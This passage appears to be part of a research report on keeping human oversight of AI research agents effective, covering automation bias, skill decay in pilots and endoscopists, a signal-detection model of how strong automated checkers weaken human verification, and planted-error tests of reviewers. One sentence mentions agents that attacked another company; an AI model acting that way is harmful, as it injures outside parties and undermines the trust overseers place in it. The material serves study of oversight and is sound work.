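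One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The experiments with imperfect automation somewhat support the objection, because people did learn when to trust it. But the system in those experiments stayed the same. Researchers may get a new model every few months, with different weaknesses, and habits suited to the old one could mislead them.

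Others expect better tools to solve the problem by showing the agent's reasoning, explanations and full logs. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but note that people rarely examine explanations in detail and that the explanations may be wrong. A reviewer who is tired also needs rest more than additional logs. The helicopter experiment suggests that what a tool shows may matter more than how much it shows, since a display of possible routes did not impair pilots' decisions but a display that picked a route did.

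The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences can't produce them if the raters miss the faults. This reply is convincing for present systems, given that OpenAI's agents attacked another company. It is weaker as a prediction, because AI reviewers might eventually detect more errors than tired people do.

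### From operators to researchers

The classic experiments studied work unlike AI research. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what applied to office automation. They observe that automation research typically covers tasks of perception and movement, often in emergencies, and question how far lessons from plane crashes and nuclear accidents apply to offices. AI research differs from flying a plane even more than office work does, because its results are uncertain even when everyone works well.

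The type of failure also differs. NASA training slides distinguish failing to notice that something is wrong from failing to understand what is wrong. In the pooled takeover experiments, the automation broke down completely, so participants knew they had to act. A research agent that uses a flawed dataset may produce a tidy report and set off no alarm. Noticing the problem is then harder than understanding it, and the takeover experiments barely test whether people notice.

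Once a researcher does notice a failure, they usually have more time to respond than a pilot, who may have seconds to recover an aircraft. The researcher can stop the agents and spend a day reading the code, so the delays measured in the laboratory should matter much less in AI research. However, Vu and colleagues report that people take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure.

The time before anyone notices a failure is a greater danger. Suppose an agent introduces an error into the test data, nobody finds it for three weeks, and agents run ten experiments a day with those data. By then, 210 results are suspect, and the team may have dropped good ideas or scaled up bad ones because of them. Even if a person then took over perfectly, the team would not recover the lost time.

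Supervising several agents makes failures harder to notice. Multitasking slows people's return to control, according to Vu and colleagues. Gawron cites an analysis of 143 aviation incidents, where the main problem with situation awareness was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by other tasks. Both results should apply to supervising AI agents, because they depend on limited attention and not on anything specific to aircraft.

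The limit on attention is easy to estimate. If each agent produces something to review every *T* minutes, and a review takes *c* minutes, one person can keep up with at most

*T* / *c*

agents. With ten-minute reviews every forty minutes, that is four agents, and only if the person does nothing else. If it takes two more minutes to recall what each agent was doing, the limit falls to three. Someone who runs eight has to let work wait, skip reviews or spend less than half the necessary time on each. The formula assumes that reviews arrive evenly. In practice, several agents may finish at once.

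Automation bias should also carry over to AI research, since it appears in tasks as different as flying and sorting characters, and the developers' shortcuts look much like it. The boundary between analysis and choice is a reasonable guide for researchers, but there is too little evidence on takeover to call it an established rule. The boundary may be less clear in research, because an agent that decides which results to show and describes one as promising has largely chosen the next experiment, even if a person formally decides.

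No one knows how large any of these effects is in AI research, or which level of automation is best. The experiments on levels lasted minutes or hours and used fixed rules and faults that the experimenters understood. They can't show whether a researcher who has supervised agents for months would notice a plausible but wrong analysis, or whether reading the agents' work closely for part of each week would prevent the loss of awareness.

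## Evidence that unused skills decline

Skill decay takes longer to reverse than a loss of situation awareness. An engineer who has lost track of a training run can usually regain situation awareness in minutes or hours by reading the logs. But an engineer whose skills have decayed, and who no longer remembers how to diagnose a failed run, needs practice or retraining, however good the logs are.

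Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described both problems in industrial plants where operators had gone from controlling a process to watching a computer control it. Operators who ran a plant by hand kept a mental picture of its current state, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. The picture took time to build, so operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have that time.

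Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who spends long enough only monitoring the process may become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

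As automation improves, people step in less often and get less practice at it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She based this argument on earlier research and did not establish how much skill people lose or how quickly.

### How much people lose, and how fast

The best-known estimates come from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. They pooled studies in which people learned a task, went some time without practising it and then took a test. The table gives their results as reported in Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023). Losses are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the original scores.

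| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Each row of the table pools different tasks and people, which is why skill appears to fall for two weeks and then recover without practice, as no one person's skill would. More than half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year, so the table is least reliable for the long gaps that matter most to a laboratory.

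The type of task made a clearer difference. People lost 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. They lost 1.02 on tasks scored by accuracy and 0.33 on tasks scored by speed. Someone out of practice may therefore work almost as fast as before but make many more mistakes. Tatel warns, however, that speed and accuracy are hard to compare because people can trade one for the other.

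Tatel also ran a much larger meta-analysis, limited to skills that involve movement, such as resuscitating a patient. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article that reports largely the same analysis, estimates that people lose half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months.

When Tatel applied the 1998 method to movement skills alone, the loss of accuracy in the first week was 0.13 instead of 1.01, probably because Arthur and colleagues had included tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Research is mental work, but it isn't much like memorizing nonsense syllables. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear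 linear relationship with the length of disuse. All of these reviews found that unused skills decline, but none provides a rate that a laboratory could apply to debugging or data analysis.

People also relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest studies, a researcher who had learned to type tested how quickly he could relearn the skill after 25 years without practice, and again after 50, when he was over 80. Fast relearning helps a laboratory that can stop its agents for a week while staff get back into practice, but is less useful to a reviewer who has to judge an important result today.

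Relearning during a test can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't read code for a year finds 4 of 10 planted errors in a first batch, then 7 and 8 in the next two. The reviewer missed most of the errors in the first batch, but the average of 6.3 looks tolerable. Tatel suspects that many published estimates of skill loss are too low for this reason.

Even occasional practice seems to slow the decline. Tatel found that accuracy lasted longer when people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap, such as an earlier test. A laboratory that tests its reviewers may therefore preserve some of the skill it is measuring.

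### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are closer to AI researchers than most people in these experiments are, because they learned to do the work themselves and now spend much of their time supervising a machine that does it. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly by instruments, then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly, as had other mental skills.

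Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who were still flying. They had 16 Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours of experience, fly a simulator with and without various automatic systems. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which displays the control movements to make) turned off. None had recently practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer's route to refer to.

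The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. When they flew without either aid, only one of the 16 strayed sideways from the final approach path, and only two strayed vertically. The main exception was the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it.

The pilots did worse at keeping track of the route. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the flight without any navigation errors of this kind. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next.

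Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally report it.

| Failed instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Found the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

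Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't investigate quickly or thoroughly enough to avoid the consequences. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. An AI researcher could make the same mistake by asking the agent about an odd result and never looking at the data.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, a laboratory that rehearses the same crashed run every year may mainly teach its staff to handle that crash.

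Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so their study can't show how well the pilots performed before they began to rely on automation. Pilots who more often reported thinking about something other than the flight also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers take this as a sign that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skill to do it themselves. But the researchers measured thoughts and errors in the same session, and a distracted pilot makes more errors even if no skill has declined.

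*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used a much larger sample, with 126 randomly selected airline pilots each flying a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Pilots weren't assigned to long-haul or short-haul work at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, 15 years of experience may not protect a researcher from losing skills they no longer practice.

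These results seem to conflict with the finding that hand control lasts well, but the two studies used different measures. Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, such as those of more than 10 knots or 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how closely pilots followed the approach path. Pilots can lose precision long before they make a serious error. Bainbridge had expected fine control of timing and strength to deteriorate most.

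Pilots may not notice their skills declining. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article. But they performed all five below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate. Asking researchers whether they could still manage without agents is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

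### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors' performance without AI changed after they had got used to working with it.

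Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, as part of a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues used the records to compare 795 examinations from the three months before with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

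Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that other changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation or an existing trend could still explain it. A comparison group of doctors who never received the AI would have helped rule these out.

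Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did 47% of the examinations in the second period without AI, so they hadn't stopped practising. Three months of half-time practice seems unlikely to erase much ability in doctors with decades of experience. They may simply have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to the AI highlighting growths. That would be a change of habit, which a reminder or a few weeks without AI might reverse. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also stayed the same, so the missed growths were probably among the less dangerous ones.

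A later study in Norway did not find the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
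|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the analysis accounted for patients and other factors, so they showed no loss of skill and no clear gain. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

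The Norwegian study is stronger in some respects, because its measurements were planned in advance and it included more examinations. But it doesn't refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. It also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones doctors in Poland started to miss. And AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Together, the two studies make a loss of unaided performance plausible but don't establish it, and they suggest that it depends on how much people come to rely on the tool.

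### Skills that people never learn

A researcher who joined a laboratory in 2026 may never have debugged a training run without an agent. This would be never-skilling, or failing to acquire an ability that should have formed. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), which is about medical training, distinguishes it from deskilling, which is decline through disuse, and mis-skilling, which is learning something flawed that looks like real competence. For example, a new engineer might learn that code is correct if it passes the tests an agent wrote for it.

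Shen and Tamkin tested how programmers form skills in a 2026 experiment. According to the summary in Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), AI assistance can affect how people learn a programming library (a collection of ready-made code), and the outcome differed with how they used the AI. A laboratory may therefore be able to let beginners use AI in ways that still teach them. The participants were learning something new, and Gan and Gan caution that the experiment doesn't estimate how far an existing skill would deteriorate over time.

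Someone who once knew how to diagnose a failed run can relearn it fairly quickly, but someone who never knew needs the full training, and there may be fewer experts left to give it. Bainbridge worried about this in 1983, when former manual operators supervised most automated plants. The plants relied on skills those operators had learned from manual work, which the next generation would not have.

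A laboratory's average score can fall even if no researcher loses any skill. Suppose 100 researchers each catch 80% of planted errors. In one year, 25 leave, and new researchers who catch 50% replace them. The average drops to 72.5%, and refresher courses for the 75 who stayed would not address the cause. To distinguish lost skill from the effect of turnover, the laboratory has to compare people with their own earlier scores, and compare new researchers with what earlier recruits could do at the same stage.

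Learning with AI can also hide gaps in a person's skills. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year hospital doctor whose AI-written notes were flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind them. A supervisor who saw only the notes would not have noticed the problem.

### Rules that require practice

Some industries require regular practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, or a little over four hours a week. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

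A US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Casner and colleagues note that pilots who fly by instruments may go only six months without flying, compared with almost two years for those who fly by sight, because instrument flight is more mentally demanding.

A practice rule helps maintain only the skills used in the practice it counts. Three takeoffs and landings mostly exercise hand control, the skill that Casner and colleagues found to last best, and give little practice in navigating without a computer or diagnosing a failed instrument. A reactor operator's shift may be spent mostly monitoring a plant that runs normally. The annual test therefore matters, because it checks what the operator can do as well as how many hours they have worked.

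Regulators can also fail to find out whether people practice their skills. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up their manual flying and was not well placed to determine how often they did it. An AI company could collect this information more easily, because its logs already record which work people do without agents.

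People may not practise working without automation unless somebody requires it. Some developers turned down METR's trial because they didn't want to work without AI, so a laboratory that permits unaided work but doesn't require it will probably get little of it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators had the opposite preference and switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

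Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. For research, a simulator could be a collection of old failed runs with known causes. But Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving as well as responses to known faults. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations using agents rotate the people who oversee them and set up processes to preserve those people's expertise.

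### Which research skills are most at risk

Experienced developers described losing touch with their code in interviews, but the interviews didn't test what they could still do without an agent. The comparison with other fields therefore has to be made one skill at a time, and the table supports it by analogy rather than by measurement.

| Research skill | Closest skill in the studies | Expected decline |
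|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a training run failed | Diagnosing a failed instrument | Fast |
| Judging whether an analysis supports its conclusion | Mental tasks scored by accuracy | Fast |
| Restoring a run by hand with a rarely used procedure | Remembering flight procedures | Fast |
| Spotting contaminated or odd examples in data | Finding adenomas without AI | Unclear, since the two studies disagree |
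| Writing routine code in a familiar language | Well-practised hand control | Slow, with polish lost first |

People also need the skills in the first two rows to check an agent's work. These skills involve accuracy more than speed, and researchers get little practice in them when agents find and fix most faults. Coding itself may last longer, so a senior engineer who can still write a clean function after a year of delegating may wrongly take that as proof that they can review an agent's experiment. The pilots who lost their place on the route still handled the aircraft well, which shows that one skill can decline while another lasts.

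Research skills may decline more slowly than the averages suggest. Tatel found that people retained skill at complex tasks better than simple ones and at real-world tasks better than artificial ones, perhaps because they put more effort into learning them. Research is both complex and real-world. Researchers who read agents' work closely also still practise part of the skill, although reading a diagnosis is easier than producing one.

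Familiarity with a particular codebase falls between awareness and skill. An engineer who hasn't worked on a model's training code for six months may remember how to debug but need days or weeks to learn what agents have changed. General debugging practice wouldn't help, because the engineer needs time with that code.

People at the leading laboratories still choose what to research, so they keep practising that skill. But they may lose the hands-on experience that informs their choices. Spending a month trying to make sparse attention work gives a researcher a sense of which results are fragile, which a research lead who has only read agents' summaries may lack.

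## Testing whether researchers can still check AI's work

Studies of pilots and doctors suggest which research skills are at risk, but a laboratory has to test its own staff to find out how much skill they have. The most important skill for oversight is verification capacity, people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker. For example, if Anthropic's automated code reviewer went offline for a week, or agents began writing a kind of code it handles badly, people would have to find the bugs themselves.

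In September 2026, Gan and Gan published a mathematical model of this situation. In the model, an organization that gets a better checker can end up with people who are less able to work without it. This can happen even if managers plan sensibly and the organization bears the full cost of every missed error.

### How people and a checker combine

The model uses signal detection theory, a standard account of how people or machines tell faulty items from sound ones. Whoever checks a piece of work forms an impression of how suspicious it looks. Impressions of sound work vary around an average of 0, and those of faulty work vary around a higher average, called d′ ("d prime"), both with a standard deviation of 1. The number d′ measures sensitivity, because the two kinds of work look less alike as it rises. If the impression exceeds a cutoff, *z*, the checker raises an alarm. The share of errors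 detected is then

detection = Φ(d′ − *z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below *x*.

The cutoff depends on how many false alarms the organization will tolerate. If it accepts alarms on 5% of sound work, *z* is 1.645, and if it accepts 20%, *z* is 0.842. With a d′ of 1.645 and 5% false alarms, reviewers detect half of the errors, because Φ(0) is 0.5.

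Gan and Gan assume that evidence from different sources adds up when it is measured in squared sensitivity:

d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker.

The baseline is people's ability to detect errors without special training. In Gan and Gan's example it is 0.25, enough to detect about 13% of errors at a 5% false alarm rate. Human skill is the ability that training and practice add. When the automated checker fails, its term drops to zero.

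Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already plenty. Suppose training raises human skill from 1 to 2. Detection then rises from about 59% to 68% with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, but only from 99.4% to 99.6% with a strong checker that contributes 16. The training costs the same but prevents about fifty times as many missed errors with the weak checker. An organization that weighs the cost of training against the errors it prevents will therefore buy less of it when its checker is strong.

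### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan calculated how an organization that minimizes its total expected costs would respond to three checkers. The organization can keep some routine work for people to practise on, or pay for separate training. Skill fades by 15% per period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods. The table shows what happens when the checker works for a long time and then fails, with false alarms at 5% throughout.

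| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization misses fewer than 1% of errors while the checker works and almost 79% when the checker first fails. The organization starts rebuilding skill immediately, so its detection rate recovers, but after ten periods the rate is still about six percentage points lower than that of the organization with the weakest checker.

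These percentages follow from values that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict what would happen at any real company. Over a long series of working periods and outages, the organization with the best checker still misses fewer errors overall, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During outages alone, it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. A laboratory might accept missing more errors during outages if they are bugs in an internal dashboard, but not if they are in the tests that determine whether a model is safe to release.

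A laboratory that doesn't accept this trade-off could set a minimum, such as detecting at least half of all errors at any point in an outage. In Gan and Gan's example, the organizations with the two weaker checkers already meet this minimum, so it adds nothing to their total costs. It adds about 15% for the organization with the best checker.

Organizations have less reason to maintain skill if most of the harm from their errors falls on other people. With the middle checker, an organization that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors, instead of 50%, when the checker first fails. This could apply to AI companies, since a flaw in a widely used model harms many people outside the company.

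### Accepting more false alarms

During an outage, reviewers can catch more errors by flagging more of the work. When the best checker fails, the remaining human sensitivity is a d′ of about 0.86 (0.856 before rounding). At a false-alarm rate of 5%, people detect

Φ(0.856 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.789) ≈ 21.5%

of errors. At 20%, they detect

Φ(0.856 − 0.842) = Φ(0.014) ≈ 50.6%.

The improvement comes entirely from a lower cutoff, not from greater skill among the reviewers. The lower cutoff also creates more work. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to the code during the outage, 50 of them faulty. At the 5% rate, reviewers flag about 48 sound changes and catch 11 faulty ones. At the 20% rate, they flag 190 sound changes and catch 25 faulty ones. They investigate about ten more sound changes for each additional error they catch, which may be worthwhile for a week but not for a year.

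In the extreme case, reviewers would flag everything, and nothing would be merged until the checker was available again. A laboratory that can wait that long has little need for human checking skill as a backup.

### A reserve to cover the training delay

A company might plan to retrain its reviewers once the checker fails, but the reviewers would still have to make decisions before the training took effect. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the company would need at the start. In their example, the company needs a skill of 1 throughout the outage, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training begins when the checker fails but takes four periods to help.

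The reviewers make their first decision at the moment of failure, before any more skill fades. They make three more decisions before the training helps, and lose 10% of their skill before each of those three. Skill therefore fades three times in the four-period delay, and the starting amount must be at least

1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

From there, skill falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.000 at the fourth decision. If it had started at 1, it would have fallen to 0.729.

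Skill is measured in squared sensitivity here, so a 37% reserve doesn't mean 37% more reviewers or 37% more errors detected. Suppose the company wants reviewers to detect 90% of errors without the checker, with a 5% false alarm rate, which requires a skill of 8.31. To still have that skill at the fourth decision, they would have to detect about 96% of errors at the start of the outage. If they started at 90%, they would detect about 81% by the fourth decision.

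The company can hold a smaller reserve if new reviewers are due to finish training during the outage, if checking work by hand keeps the existing reviewers in practice, or if the outage ends before the training would have helped.

### Assumptions, and where the result reverses

The calculations cover only the time after someone notices that the checker has failed. If the checker stops detecting one kind of bug and nobody realizes, reviewers have no reason to lower their cutoff or start training. The model also assumes that errors are no more common during outages than at other times, although one bad software update could both disable the checker and introduce bugs.

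Evidence from different sources can be added up only if the sources are independent. If a reviewer and an automated checker both rely on the same wrong reference answer, the checker's result adds little to the reviewer's. The model leaves out automation bias and situation awareness, so people may do worse than it implies even while the checker works.

The central result also assumes that people add evidence while the checker is working. If human skill mattered only during outages, improving how the checker performs when it works would not by itself make that skill less valuable. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing detailed diagnostics that only an expert can interpret. A laboratory with such a tool might have good reason to train its staff more.

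A strict limit on false alarms can also reverse the result, so that a weak checker makes human skill more valuable. If reviewers may flag only 1% of sound work, *z* is 2.326, and weak evidence rarely exceeds the cutoff. Suppose other evidence gives a d′² of 0.5. One more unit of human skill then raises detection by 8.3 percentage points. If a weak checker has already added one unit, the same increase in skill raises detection by 9.3 points, because the total is now closer to the cutoff.

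Gan and Gan show that this reversal can happen only if the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the checker detects fewer than half of the errors. A checker that detects at least half on its own from the baseline evidence still reduces the incentive to maintain skill. The reversal therefore matters little for a laboratory with a strong checker, which is also the kind most likely to let its people's skills decline.

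The declines researchers found in colonoscopy and manual flying are consistent with the model, but they don't show that better checking caused a loss of skill. For AI research, the model is a hypothesis that laboratories could test.

### What planted-error tests have found

A laboratory can't calculate what share of the errors in a real piece of research a reviewer found, because nobody knows how many it contains. It can calculate the share for errors that it planted itself. Scientific journals have tested their reviewers this way. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, also found that training may improve error detection only slightly. A laboratory should therefore measure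 how well its people check work before it introduces a new checker, rather than assume that they already catch nearly everything.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test close to the situation in an AI laboratory. The team planted 36 misstatements in an AI-written paper about a real machine-learning project and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code and could not use AI. The other four also had an AI auditor that could search the AI agent's complete research records. The researchers with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the four without it found one in total.

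With only four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The auditor's group also had the research records, so the test can't separate the value of the AI from the value of the records. The low scores don't show that anyone had lost skill, because Queen and colleagues had removed the easiest errors and an hour is not long to understand somebody else's project. The test does show that a reviewer who has the code and a deadline but no AI may find few errors.

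Automated checkers can also overlook a lot when they lack information. In a separate test, Queen and colleagues had AI auditors look for 25 falsified claims in a list of 50. They scored the auditors by F1, which combines the share of false claims found with the share of flagged claims that were actually false, where 1 is perfect. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the full research records and 0.268 with only the report. A laboratory with incomplete records may therefore lose most of its checker's value even if the checker keeps running.

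A second AI checker might serve as a backup, which would reduce the need for human skill. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would probably have risen as the systems' findings were combined.

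*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study in which nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that the panel was worth about two independent votes, which is a reason for caution about backup checkers. The two findings are compatible, because different systems may catch some different errors and still miss many of the same ones. A laboratory can measure this overlap by running both checkers on the same planted errors, since a backup gives little protection if it misses the same errors as the main checker.

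Researchers have also used planted errors to study how an AI's review affects the person who reads it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 software developers reviewed small programs with planted flaws. They found a median of 50% of the flaws whether or not they were given a review by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% of the flaws on average, and developers who saw them added little because they concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had flagged. Developers without AI commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review.

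The study used GPT-4, and a current model would find many more of the flaws. But reviewers may still concentrate on whatever the AI flags, however good it is. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. This would also give them regular practice at working without AI.

### A test that an AI company could run

An AI company could run a planted-error test every quarter, starting with a choice of which kinds of error it most needs to catch. Gan and Gan suggest leakage between training and test data, an inappropriate statistical test, or a sign error. Litvak's results are a reason to include omissions, such as a deleted warning that the team used the same data to choose and evaluate a model.

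The errors go into copies of code and analyses that experts have already verified, so an error that everyone misses can't reach a real model. Experts who did not plant the errors then confirm that each one is a mistake. In *Tampered ML* (2026), AI systems judged machine-learning experiments in which researchers had planted flaws. People with graduate training checked a sample and considered some of the altered designs legitimate alternatives or trade-offs. If a company counted such cases as errors, it would penalize reviewers who rightly accepted them.

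Each reviewer gets a mix of faulty and sound cases, and checks half of them with the AI checker and half without. The company assigns cases to the two conditions at random and uses new ones every quarter, so nobody can remember the answers. Reviewers need the code and logs they would have during a real outage. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study in which people guided a coding agent after seeing only its visible output. The agent never completed the full task, because the output didn't show people where the bugs were.

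Reviewers should also rate how confident they are in each answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects, and many ran only generic checks. If a laboratory's reviewers are as confident when they miss errors as when they catch them, the laboratory can't rely on them to ask for help when they need it.

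The company can calculate d′ from the results by subtracting the *z* value for the detection rate from the cutoff for the false-alarm rate, where the *z* value has the opposite sign when detection is above one half. In the usual notation,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. The sound cases matter because detection can fall when skill hasn't. Suppose reviewers detect 80% of errors with 20% false alarms in one quarter, and 70% with 10% in the next. Their d′ is 1.68 in the first quarter and 1.81 in the second. They have become more reluctant to raise an alarm but no worse at telling faulty work from sound.

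Comparing the two halves of the test also shows whether reviewers make good use of the checker. If they detect 50% of errors alone and 80% with the checker, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases, their d′² rises from 2.7 to 6.2, a gain of about 3.5. If the checker scores 6.25 by itself, reviewers are getting only a little over half of its value. They may be deferring to it when it is wrong, or it may mostly find errors they would have found anyway. Testing the checker on recent work each quarter would also reveal whether it has become worse.

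### How many cases the test needs

A small test can miss a large decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the detection rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

planted errors in each round. For a ten-point fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290. Thirty reviewers could cover them with about ten errors each.

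The formula assumes that all answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.1 between them and ten answers per reviewer, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 550. Testing the same people every quarter reduces this number, because each person's general ability largely cancels out of the comparison.

Even the smaller number takes a lot of work. Reviewing 290 planted errors and as many sound cases, at half an hour each, takes 290 hours, or almost ten hours per reviewer each quarter. Those hours cover only the half of the test done without the checker. A team of ten that reviewed 100 planted errors per round could reliably detect only a fall of about 18 points. A small team would do better to combine results from several quarters.

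At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a fall from 80% to 70% means losing about 25% of the skill that Gan and Gan's model measures. If unused skill fades by 10% every three months, that loss takes about eight months. A quarterly test of this size would therefore probably miss the loss from a single quarter, but should show the trend within a year.

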